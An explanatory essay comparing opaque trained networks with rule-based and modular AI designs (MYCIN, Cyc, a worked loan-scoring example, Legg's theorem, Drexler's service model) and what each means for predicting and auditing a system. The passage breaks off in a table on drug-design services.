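# Black-box general AI and rule-based, modular design: which is likely, and how predictable each would be

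## What black-box, rule-based and modular mean, and what it is to predict a system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Such a system could be one large network, trained on data, whose reasoning nobody can read. It could also be an assembly of components that people choose, inspect and replace, some of which follow explicit rules. The design affects how well people can predict what the system will do, and how much they can do about it when it goes wrong.

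A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose inner workings are either hidden or too hard for them to understand. For example, a bank can keep a simple formula secret, while a neural network may still be unreadable even if anyone can download every number in it. The opposite is an *inspectable* system, whose steps a competent person can read and relate to what it does.

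### How training produces a network

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture or an encoded piece of text. These pass through layers of simple units called neurons, and the numbers that come out represent the answer. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training repeatedly runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, an algorithm automatically adjusts billions of numbers in a general-purpose model this way, millions of times.

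People choose the data, the layout of the layers and the measure of error, but they do not write the reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and deeper layers may combine edges into faces, though no programmer coded either. Language models learn from text in the same way, and developers then train them further by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Many models now also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. That text is another output of the network, so reading it is not the same as reading the computation that produced it.

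The 2025 edition said that developers understand little about how their models work internally, and that the existing techniques for finding out are unreliable. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to work out how a network computes its outputs by examining its internals.

### How a rule-based program works

A *rule-based system* acts on explicit statements, usually if-then rules that people wrote. A famous early one is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford began in 1972 to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule, RULE036, in both code and English: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is bacteroides.

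The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose the laboratory is sure of the stain and the shape but is certain only to degree 0.5 that the organism is anaerobic. The program multiplies the lowest of the three values, 0.5, by the rule's 0.6, which gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.3.

MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To recommend a drug, it needs the organism's identity, so it retrieves every rule that concludes something about identity, including RULE036. To test RULE036, it needs the stain, and if no rule supplies that, it displays a question for the doctor. Once it has identified the organism as bacteroides, it applies RULE060. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reproduces this rule, which lists clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99 each, erythromycin at 0.57 and two weaker candidates.

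At any question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule being tested, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. When one user asked why the program had ruled out streptococcus, it cited RULE033, which requires a spherical organism, and the fact that this organism was not spherical.

### Written or learned, one piece or many

AI systems differ in whether people wrote their behaviour or training produced it, and in whether they are one piece or *modular*. A modular system has parts with defined jobs and interfaces, and someone can test or replace each part separately. All four combinations exist, although people often talk as if the choice were between neural networks and tidy assemblies of rules.

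| | One piece | Many pieces |
|---|---|---|
| **Written** | A tangled hand-written program | MYCIN |
| **Learned** | ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | The original ChatGPT Voice |

Each MYCIN rule was meant to be one piece of medical knowledge, and van Melle reports that experts could add, delete or change a rule without drastically affecting the rest. Hand-written code need not be this modular. Galliers complained in 1988 that problem-solving programs often leave the properties of their agents implicit in the whole, so that it is impossible "to investigate the role or effects of any individual aspect". The passage appears in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

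Voice assistants built from trained models can be modular or use a single model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice chained three models: one transcribed the user's speech, one wrote a reply and one turned the reply into sound. Advanced Voice Mode did all of this in a single model. A network is *end-to-end* if developers train it as a whole to turn raw input into final output. The chain was slow and lost information between models, and the single model ran faster and more smoothly. Yet OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, still recommends the chain where each stage has to be visible or replaceable, for instance to store a transcript or run a policy check before any audio plays. Engineers can read the text that passes between the three models, but each model is still as much a black box.

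Many systems fall between the four boxes. A *neurosymbolic* system joins trained networks to explicit symbols, rules or programs. One example is AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal level on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A *mixture of experts* is a network in which each input activates only some of the trained sub-networks. Despite its name, it hardly counts as modular, because nobody chose what each sub-network does. The classification also depends on where one draws the boundary, since a modular product can contain an opaque network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with filters, web access and a chat interface.

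### Three kinds of prediction

Predicting a system can mean predicting *single actions*, or what it will do in a given case. It can also mean predicting *rates*, or how often it will succeed or fail over many cases. Or it can mean *proving limits*, showing that under stated assumptions the system cannot do certain things, whatever its input. The usual tool for proving limits is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, though the proof may not rule out failures that the specification's writer didn't foresee.

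Systems with the same average performance can differ in how predictable their failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with an average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can predict fairly well whether a trip will go wrong. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern, so their passengers have only the average to go by.

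The passenger here predicts only whether the trip will succeed, not each turn of the wheel. Often that is all people want. A firm that orders a marketing speech from a language model hopes for something original, but would like to know beforehand that the speech will persuade people and offend nobody. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could expect it to win without knowing its next move. Prediction is also different from explanation. If a delivery robot loses a parcel, an engineer may work out the cause the next morning, even if they had no way to predict the loss.

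*Controllability* is how far operators can restrict, correct, stop or remove a behaviour. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, covers intervention by a human or another external agent, and it treats the handover of control as having drawbacks and being able to fail. *Auditability* is how far an outsider can establish what a system did, why, and what else it might do. Neither is the same as prediction, since an operator can switch off a machine without being able to predict what it would do next.

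### One loan application, two designs

Suppose a bank looks at three facts about an applicant: the debt ratio (here, the share of available credit already in use), the number of late payments and the average age of the applicant's accounts. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, lists all three among the inputs of the credit-scoring company FICO. One applicant has a debt ratio of 35%, one late payment and accounts that are six years old on average. The bank's rule list is short:

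1. Three or more late payments: refuse.
2. Debt ratio above 40%: refuse.
3. Accounts under a year old on average: send to a loan officer.
4. Anyone else: approve.

The applicant reaches rule 4 and gets the loan, and anyone with the list could have predicted this. It is nearly as easy to prove that no applicant with a debt ratio above 40% can get automatic approval, because approval happens only at rule 4 and nobody above 40% gets past rule 2. But the list doesn't show how many approved borrowers will repay. The bank needs records of past loans to estimate that.

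Now take a small network. It receives the debt ratio *d* (0.35 for this applicant), the late payments divided by ten, *l* (0.1), and the account age divided by twenty years, *a* (0.3), with anything above 1 counting as 1. Suppose training on old loans has left these weights in its two neurons and its output:

- first neuron: *h₁* = max(0, 2*d* + *l* − *a*)
- second neuron: *h₂* = max(0, *a* − *d* + *l*)
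- score = 0.8 − 0.5*h₁* + 0.4*h₂*, with approval at 0.5 or more

For this applicant *h₁* is 0.5, *h₂* is 0.05 and the score is 0.57, so the loan is approved. Anyone with the weights can predict this decision by hand as well as before, but the calculation no longer provides a reason for it. Late payments lower the score through the first neuron and raise it through the second, and neither neuron matches anything a loan officer would recognise. Real training data produce similar oddities. Lipton describes a model that learned to treat asthma as lowering a patient's risk of death from pneumonia, because the asthmatic patients in the records had received more aggressive treatment.

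The network also has a policy that nobody chose. An applicant who has used 80% of their credit, has never paid late and has twenty-year-old accounts scores 0.58, which is slightly better than the first applicant's score. A test on past customers would miss this if none of them were like this applicant.

The bank can prove that the network never approves anyone with a debt ratio of 90% or more by calculating with ranges instead of exact inputs. When *d* is at least 0.9, *h₁* is at least 0.8 and *h₂* is at most 1.1, so the score is at most 0.84. That bound is well over the threshold, so it doesn't prove the claim. It is too loose because it combines no late payments in the first neuron with ten in the second, and no applicant has both. If the bank splits the range of late payments into ten slices and calculates a bound for each, the highest bound is 0.48, which is below the threshold and proves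 the claim for every possible applicant.

Luca Pulina and the engineer Armando Tacchella automated this cycle of approximating, checking and refining for small networks in 2009. In MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Tacchella explains that the resulting proof guarantees the output will stay between a set minimum and maximum, whatever the input. He adds that the proof doesn't show which neuron carries out which piece of reasoning. So a system can be opaque and still have proven limits. A general-purpose model has billions of numbers, compared with nine in this network, which is far too many to work through by hand. The practical way to find out what such a model does with an input is to run it.

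The bank estimates rates for the network and the rule list in the same way, by testing each on past loans and counting the results. Those rates hold as long as new applicants resemble the old ones, but they may not. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit, which makes them no better at repaying.

### Why the people judged might want to see inside

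*The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014), a handbook chapter by a philosopher and an AI safety researcher, begins its argument with a similar bank. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that its algorithm isn't given applicants' race. Yet approvals of black applicants have been falling, and when investigators submit ten equally qualified applications, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests), an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born or once lived in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example to argue for AI that is "transparent to inspection", which is an argument about auditability. The investigators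 could detect the pattern by submitting test applications, but finding its cause required examining the algorithm itself.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend predictability on other grounds. Courts follow precedent even where a fresh judgment might be better, because people need to know how a court will treat a contract before they sign it. They argue that an algorithm that takes over such a social function should also be predictable to the people it governs. They also want someone to be accountable when the system fails, and worry that an official who can override it would rather blame the AI than risk a personal mistake.

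A system can meet one of these demands and fail another. If a bank rewrote its four rules every week, its system would be perfectly transparent, but no applicant could rely on it. Transparency can also make a system less robust against manipulation, which is another item on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's list, because applicants who know the exact thresholds can arrange their affairs to pass them, as Lipton's credit-limit trick shows.

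### The common view of 2013 and its open questions

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, described what he called a common view of how transparency relates to reliability, though he said he could not identify a consensus. On this view, testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and a transparent system also allows other checks, such as formal verification. Logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, but the most powerful methods are among the least transparent. The advice that follows is to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones more transparent.

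The point about power has held up, since most leading general-purpose models are now transformers, a single family of deep networks. The claim that logic-based systems are the readable ones is weaker, and Muehlhauser himself raised three questions about the view.

He first asked how scale affects transparency. A logical system of 200 rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network (a web of linked probabilities) with 200 nodes, but that may not hold with 100,000 of each. Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently readable. His strictest test is whether a person could take the input and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. By that test, an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and the nine-number loan network would certainly be more transparent than 100,000 rules. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable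 Models* (2025) separates the complexity of the one rule that fires from the complexity of the whole set, which grows with the number and length of the rules. This distinction suggests that with 100,000 rules, an auditor might still be able to read why one applicant was turned down, but nobody could tell from reading the list what it would do with every other applicant.

Muehlhauser also doubted whether labels such as "logic-based" reliably predict transparency. Decision trees have long been considered readable because the path through the tree serves as the explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that such paths can contain arbitrarily many tests that make no difference to the result. The bank's four rules have the same flaw on a small scale. An applicant with a debt ratio of 50% and no late payments passes rule 1 and fails rule 2, but at that ratio the bank would refuse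 the applicant with or without late payments.

A system's transparency can come partly from its own design and partly from the interface through which people inspect it. MYCIN's rules, for example, were program code, and a doctor could read RULE036 only because the designers had kept the code uniform enough for another program to translate it into English.

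## The view that general AI has to be an opaque learned network

In 2013, it was commonly accepted as a fact that the most powerful methods are among the least transparent. Some researchers think this was inevitable. They argue that a general AI has to know an enormous amount about the world, that it can acquire this knowledge only by learning, and that nobody will be able to read what it has learned.

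Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, set this out as a dilemma in August 2025. He gives a short version in a comment on Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), an essay on whether an elegant algorithm for intelligence would be safe. Byrnes starts from the fact that tires are usually black. An AGI needs to know this and millions of similar facts, so Byrnes asks whether the fact is in the source code that people wrote.

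If the source code of a general AI has to include facts such as the colour of tires, people must write down all of common knowledge, which Byrnes considers unrealistic. Even if they managed it, the code would be too complicated to read, because the world is complicated. Otherwise, the source code must define a learning algorithm that works out such facts for itself. That algorithm might well be short and readable, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and GPT-3 is a standard example of an opaque system.

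Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. The step with the most historical support is the claim that people can't write down by hand the knowledge a general AI would need.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

The main attempt to do so is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat's staff typed in common-sense statements in a logical language, and an inference engine (a program that applies the rules of logic to stored statements) drew conclusions from them. Examples in Lenat (1995) include that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such things out because every reader knows them, so the staff had nowhere to copy them from.

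Lenat's *CYC* (1995) says in its abstract that the project had by then used a person-century of work and had about a million handwritten axioms. Lenat had first thought that a million rules would capture common sense, then two million, then four. Asked why in WIRED's *CYC-O*, he answered, "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." He also wanted another 20 to 40 million items from textbooks, newspapers and literature. Exceptions were part of the trouble. The writer David Auerbach, quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, gives the example of the statement that cats have four legs. Some cats have lost a leg and a mutant might have five, so the rule needs qualifications, and writing both rules and exceptions made the work grow rapidly. Auerbach reports that Lenat later put the requirement at 100 million assertions.

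Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history based on archival research, puts Cyc's final size at about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce. That is around 15,000 assertions per person-year, compared with roughly 10,000 in the first decade. At 15,000 per person-year, 100 million assertions would take nearly 7,000 person-years. These comparisons are loose because people have counted Cyc's contents in different ways (Auerbach's figure was 5 million after more than 25 years), but adding knowledge to Cyc clearly continued to require a lot of labor.

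According to Liu, Lenat predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would start to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. So even the project most committed to handwritten knowledge was meant to be completed by learning. Cyc never reached that stage, and Liu finds no evidence that it has general intelligence.

Cyc did find narrower uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work on selecting patients and detecting insider trading. In one case, Cyc flagged a possible insider deal after processing an organisational chart that showed two people had once sat next to each other. It had a rule that people who sit side by side know each other.

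One failed project can't prove that the approach is impossible, and being proprietary also held Cyc back. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who worked with Lenat, considered that its biggest problem from an academic perspective. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that it may explain Cyc's lukewarm reception elsewhere. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus calls Cyc "unwieldy in its implementation" as well. An open Cyc might have found more users and critics, but it would still have needed the exceptions about cats, and after forty years that looks like the more serious obstacle. In practice, Byrnes seems right that nobody will type in everything an AGI needs to know.

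The claim that a handwritten system would be unreadable anyway is weaker. At ten seconds per assertion, one person would need about 42 working years to read all 30 million in Cyc, but an auditor could still follow a single decision, as with a list of 100,000 loan rules. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that Cyc can show the full line of reasoning behind any conclusion, and that an auditor can check where the knowledge used at each step came from. GPT-3 allows much less checking than this. Even so, Lenat and Marcus thought any trustworthy general AI would have to combine Cyc's approach with that of language models.

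### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks Cyc's fate was typical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He says that when researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a general method that can use more of it performs better.

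Sutton's first example is chess, where a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. Sutton also cites a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, in which statistical methods defeated entries that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. He concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

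This argument is about performance, and it supports the opaque view less than people often assume. The chess case even counts against that view a little. Sutton notes that learning played no big role in the 1997 program. Its strength came from search, an algorithm that people write and can read. So a method can scale with computation without being a trained network. The history does count against handwritten knowledge, but Sutton doesn't discuss whether people could read the knowledge that a learning system finds.

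The lesson is also an observed regularity, not a law. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast interview, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning have conflicted in practice, but that there is no reason in principle why they must. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. Only the soft reading describes what happened in Sutton's four cases.

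Large language models (LLMs) only partly fit the bitter lesson, because they learn from text that people wrote. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton granted that LLMs use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel objected that LLMs could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton replied that one can always start from human knowledge, but that in every past case people got locked into it.

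By 2026 Sutton was calling LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, and had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build an agent whose weights keep changing while it works, because the world is far bigger than any agent or training set. Its behavior would be harder to predict than that of a model with fixed weights, because the agent would keep changing after it was tested.

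Their design does have named parts. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, which Hu's *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (2026) covered in Chinese, Sutton presented an architecture called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a skill carried out over time, and the agent plans with a model of what its options lead to. But Sutton wants the agent to decide which subproblems to set itself, and so which skills to learn. Engineers would know what each kind of part is for, but they would not have chosen what any of them contains. Sutton said AGI might still take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

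### Whether a readable learner helps

Finally, Byrnes claims that understanding a learning algorithm doesn't mean understanding what it learns. People can follow GPT-3's training procedure, for example, but not the contents of its weights. Byrnes expects other kinds of learner to produce a similar mass of unlabelled regularities, such as "if patterns 24,953 and 758,463 are both active, pattern 217,364 is slightly more likely". He thinks changing the format would not help much. An image classifier written as five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names would be only slightly easier to read than one with 100 million weights.

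In principle, though, a learned system can be readable. An algorithm can learn a decision tree from data, and people can read a small tree. A developer could require a system to store everything it learns in some such form. The claim that general AI has to be opaque therefore depends on scale, and on whether most of what the system learns consists of patterns that people have no words for. The more those patterns match concepts people already use, the weaker the claim is. This is an empirical question, and researchers have found at least some neurons in trained networks that respond to recognisable concepts.

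Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI has long held that the field could have taken a more legible path to AI. Wyeth admits to not knowing precisely what Yudkowsky had in mind, but guesses it was something like the clean, short programs that MIRI used to publish. Yudkowsky criticized Cyc for years, so he can hardly have meant entering facts by hand, as Cyc's developers did. A more plausible reading is that the facts may be unreadable as long as the machinery around them is readable. One component would turn observations into beliefs, another would choose actions and a third would score outcomes. People would understand each component well enough to prove things about the whole system.

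This is the best answer to the dilemma, because it accepts that the learned knowledge is opaque but denies that the whole system has to be. Byrnes replies that the component that scores outcomes has to refer to things in the world, and can do so only through the learned knowledge. Suppose the goal is to keep patients healthy. One of the unlabelled patterns in that knowledge has to stand for health, and if nobody can read the patterns, nobody can confirm that the goal is attached to the right one. Operators could, for example, limit how many steps ahead the system plans, but this wouldn't help much because they don't know how many steps a dangerous plan needs. So the separation would let people see how the system reaches a decision, but they would still need a way to read at least the part of its knowledge that its goals refer to.

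Yudkowsky has acknowledged that his forecast about trained networks was wrong. He said on a podcast with Lex Fridman that he used to tell people that stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to AGI, but that GPT-4 went further than he had thought the approach could. The quotation appears in a comment under *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. His error removes one reason for expecting developers to need a legible path to AGI, though it doesn't refute the idea that such a path existed. Nobody has yet built a general system that way.

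### Legg's theorem

There is also a mathematical argument that powerful learners can't be simple. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short program can learn to predict every reasonably simple sequence.

The sequences here are endless strings of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. The *complexity* of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it, so 010101... has a very low complexity. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data. The theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. The proof is short:

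1. Take any predictor *p* and build a sequence to defeat it. Run *p*, write down the opposite of its guess, run *p* again on what is written so far, and so on forever. If *p* always guesses 0, for instance, the sequence is 1111... By construction, *p* is wrong every time.
2. The program that generates this sequence consists of *p* plus a few instructions for flipping its guesses. So the sequence's complexity is at most that of *p* plus a small constant *c*.
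3. If *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence can't be one of them, so its complexity is more than *n*. The complexity of *p* is therefore more than *n* − *c*.

Legg also shows that the bound is nearly exact, since for every *n* there is a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* that can learn to predict every computable sequence of complexity at most *n*.

The result covers predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. Individual sequences can be much easier to learn. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in zeros, however complicated its beginning. Legg also proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol some program produces in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After *n* symbols, this predictor runs all programs up to *n* bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that matches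 those symbols to predict the next. The sequences that require a long predictor are therefore, in Legg's words, "practically impossible to compute", and a general AI could do without learning them.

That short predictor is useless in practice because after 100 symbols it already needs about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess. Legg notes that versions of the theorem hold for measures of complexity that count running time, so a predictor must also use about as much computation as it takes to generate the most demanding sequences it can always learn. It seems likely that a predictor that is both fast and general has to be long, because stored knowledge can save a great deal of search, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

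The theorem also doesn't show that a general AI must be unreadable. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program, which doesn't determine how easy something is to understand. A telephone directory can't be shortened much, yet anyone can look up a number in it. Legg's short predictor fits in a paragraph, but nobody could work out its hundredth guess. At most, the theorem supports the view that a general AI will be large, which was already likely given the size of the world.

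A second theorem in the paper is more relevant to predictability. Beyond some level of complexity, which Legg estimates at around 1,000 bits, no consistent system of mathematics can prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to that level, even though such programs exist. Legg infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, as developing trained networks has been. But the theorem concerns proofs of a program's full learning power. An operator usually wants to prove something much narrower, such as that the loan network never approves anyone with a debt ratio of 90% or more, and Legg's result doesn't prevent that.

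### Wyeth's glass box

Wyeth uses Legg's first theorem to explain why an AI that starts out transparent would not stay so, in an essay Wyeth fairly calls "intuitive speculation". Wyeth observes that the algorithm for training a transformer is fairly simple, but that people care about how well the finished model predicts, not how well the algorithm predicts during training. The finished model can pick up new patterns from the text it is given. By that stage the predictor is a language model with everything it has absorbed, rather than a simple algorithm, and Legg's theorem suggests that a predictor this capable has to be complicated.

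The theorem applies to any program, including a trained one. But no language model can learn every sequence up to some high complexity, so Legg's bound gives no figure for GPT-3 or its successors. Wyeth's picture of a short "kernel" that grows complicated as it learns is still convincing, because this is what happens when developers train a network.

Wyeth also argues that perfectly compressed data look like noise, since any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, then a mind full of deep knowledge might look like noise from outside. Engineers routinely round off the weights of today's networks with little loss, which shows that these networks are far from that limit. The argument may therefore describe some ideal learner, but it can't explain why GPT-3 is hard to read.

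To Wyeth, it isn't clear that starting from a short algorithm makes a system any safer once the algorithm has modified itself into something unreadable. A complicated algorithm that optimises the same thing may be about as safe. We also can't tell what a system is optimising just because its algorithm is simple. For example, a transformer's first training stage has the exact and simple target of predicting the next piece of text, but it is still uncertain what the resulting model will pursue. Wyeth still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to produce somewhat more elegant algorithms, and hopes they will be much safer. One commenter adds that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures, though a safe one would have to rule out all of them.

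### The dispute over "inscrutable matrices"

Yudkowsky and others often call the weights of a trained network "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a grid of numbers). In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn replies that a substantially more readable alternative probably doesn't exist, and that the real alternatives may be worse.

The essay first argues that general intelligence probably requires a great many simple connected units. Evolution produced brains of this kind in widely separated species. Engineers spent decades on specialised programs for vision, speech and translation, which networks overtook within a few years. Several commenters found the evolutionary argument unconvincing because evolution works by small changes to living tissue and so might never find better designs. One said that animals have legs although wheels or treads are more efficient on most terrain. The engineering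 record is the stronger evidence, and it is largely the same evidence Sutton uses.

The next argument compares digital networks with other kinds of network. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, which makes the order of events hard to follow. An analogue machine could store its weights in physical components, and just reading one weight might then be a major task. A digital network computes in synchronized steps, and anyone who has its file can copy the network, stop it and inspect any number in it. This comparison seems correct, but it doesn't cover designs that aren't networks, so it supports the view only for readers who accept the first argument.

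The essay's most important claim is that GPT-4 is hard to understand because of its subject matter, not its matrices. A model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 must represent more or less everything that people write about, and the essay treats it as obvious that no other kind of model could do this more simply. One commenter imagined a team of programmers writing such a system by hand in Python, with a chess engine, an algebra package and a long list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changed that entry to Canada, penguins would appear in the program's poems about Canada and vanish from those about Antarctica. The program would be huge, because it would have to cover the same subject matter, but it would be far easier to inspect and correct than GPT-4. Nobody knows how to write such a program, but if it is possible, size alone doesn't explain why GPT-4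 is hard to understand.

Another commenter, who accepted that readable alternatives were hopeless, said from experience with real networks that their structure also causes problems. They store several concepts in the same neurons and are hard to divide into meaningful units. The essay's author conceded that the essay had made the work sound too easy. The matrices therefore probably cause part of the difficulty, though no one can say how much.

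Another objection is that the essay contradicts itself. It cites successes in interpreting networks as a reason for hope, but interpreting a network means recovering a structure that people can write down and understand. If that structure exists, the objection goes, people could in principle have written it directly instead of training an opaque network and then deciphering it. Thane Ruthenis, for example, has a research agenda for building readable models of the world.

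1a3orn answered that the existence of a readable form doesn't mean anyone could have found it without the network. Any network built from neurons like those in the bank's loan example can apparently be turned into a decision tree that behaves identically. With two neurons, there are at most four cases, because each neuron either outputs zero or computes a plain sum. In the case that covers the first applicant, the score reduces to 0.8 − 1.4*d* − 0.1*l* + 0.9*a*. This formula shows more clearly than the original weights that debt counts heavily against the applicant, old accounts count in favour, and late payments hardly matter. But every added neuron can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons and 300 inputs, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to 1a3orn, an algorithm that had to find such a tree directly might still be searching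 billions of years from now.

The objector replied that interpretability researchers look for the actual method that training discovered, which may be much more compact than an equivalent tree. Training finds that method blindly and with limited computation, so the objector argued that deliberate design ought to need fewer steps. Another participant pointed to chess, where programmers wrote good rules for evaluating positions by hand until trained networks replaced those rules, and expected the handwritten approach to be slower wherever both were available.

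The objection shows that a network being hard to understand doesn't prove a readable equivalent is impossible, but not that people could reach one without a network to learn from. "Fewer steps" also assumes a theory of the subject that the designers may not have. Chess evaluation is the best example either side produced, but it covers only one board game, whose rules were known in advance.

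## The view that general capability will come from many separate services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of AI services could do everything people want from an AGI, even if no single service could. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. By contrast, both sides in the dispute over inscrutable matrices mostly picture general AI as a single system.

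Drexler contrasts Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) with what he calls an AGI agent, a single system that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. He thinks CAIS describes how people were already developing AI, and he recommends that they continue that way.

### What a service is

A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. Services typically have limits on what they deliver, what resources they use and how long they take. Drexler's main example is translation, in which the system receives a text and outputs it in another language. The system may need broad knowledge, since knowing chemistry helps in translating a chemistry paper, but its task ends when it delivers the translation.

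No fixed list of services would be general, because someone will always need a task done that isn't on it. Drexler therefore includes the service of developing new services. A client describes a need, and development services clarify the request, choose a design, train a system, test it and deliver it. Drexler equates this open-ended ability to develop new capabilities with general intelligence, and argues that it can be separate from the systems that use those capabilities.

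This sounds odd because learning and competence go together in people. We call children intelligent when they learn quickly, but we call experts intelligent for what they can already do. Software developers routinely separate learning from competence by training a model, freezing it and releasing the frozen copy.

### Why automated research need not produce a self-improving agent

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often imagined one system repeatedly rewriting itself. Drexler accepts that such an explosion is possible, but thinks it doesn't require a system of that kind:

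1. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, since people do those too.
2. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything.
3. Better tools for one task speed up the others, so the whole field accelerates while each tool still does one job.

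A self-improving agent would have to contain all these research functions and run them on its own. Drexler sees no gain in this, because "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents".

He also argues that shared learning is cheaper. If *N* robots send their experience to one development centre, they collect a given amount of it in 1/*N* of the time one robot would need, and each bears 1/*N* of the training cost. If developers also correct each new kind of error after it first happens, a particular robot among 10,000 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one to make a given error. A robot that learned alone would have to make all the mistakes itself. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to release frozen systems and update them centrally, which also lets them test each version before release.

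Although these arguments show that nobody needs a self-improving agent, Drexler expects people to build one unless someone actively prevents it, because many want to. He adds that advanced services would make building one easier.

### A drug, service by service

Drexler applies the model to engineering design and biomedical research. His design system starts with a conversation, turns it into a technical specification, and then repeatedly proposes, simulates and scores candidates. The table extends this plan to an imaginary arthritis drug, using handovers and numbers that are only illustrative.

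| Service | What it passes on | Where a person can look |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | A written brief: a daily tablet that is safe with common heart drugs | Doctors and patients correct the brief |
| Specification | Numerical targets for potency, toxicity and cost | A pharmacologist compares the targets with the brief |
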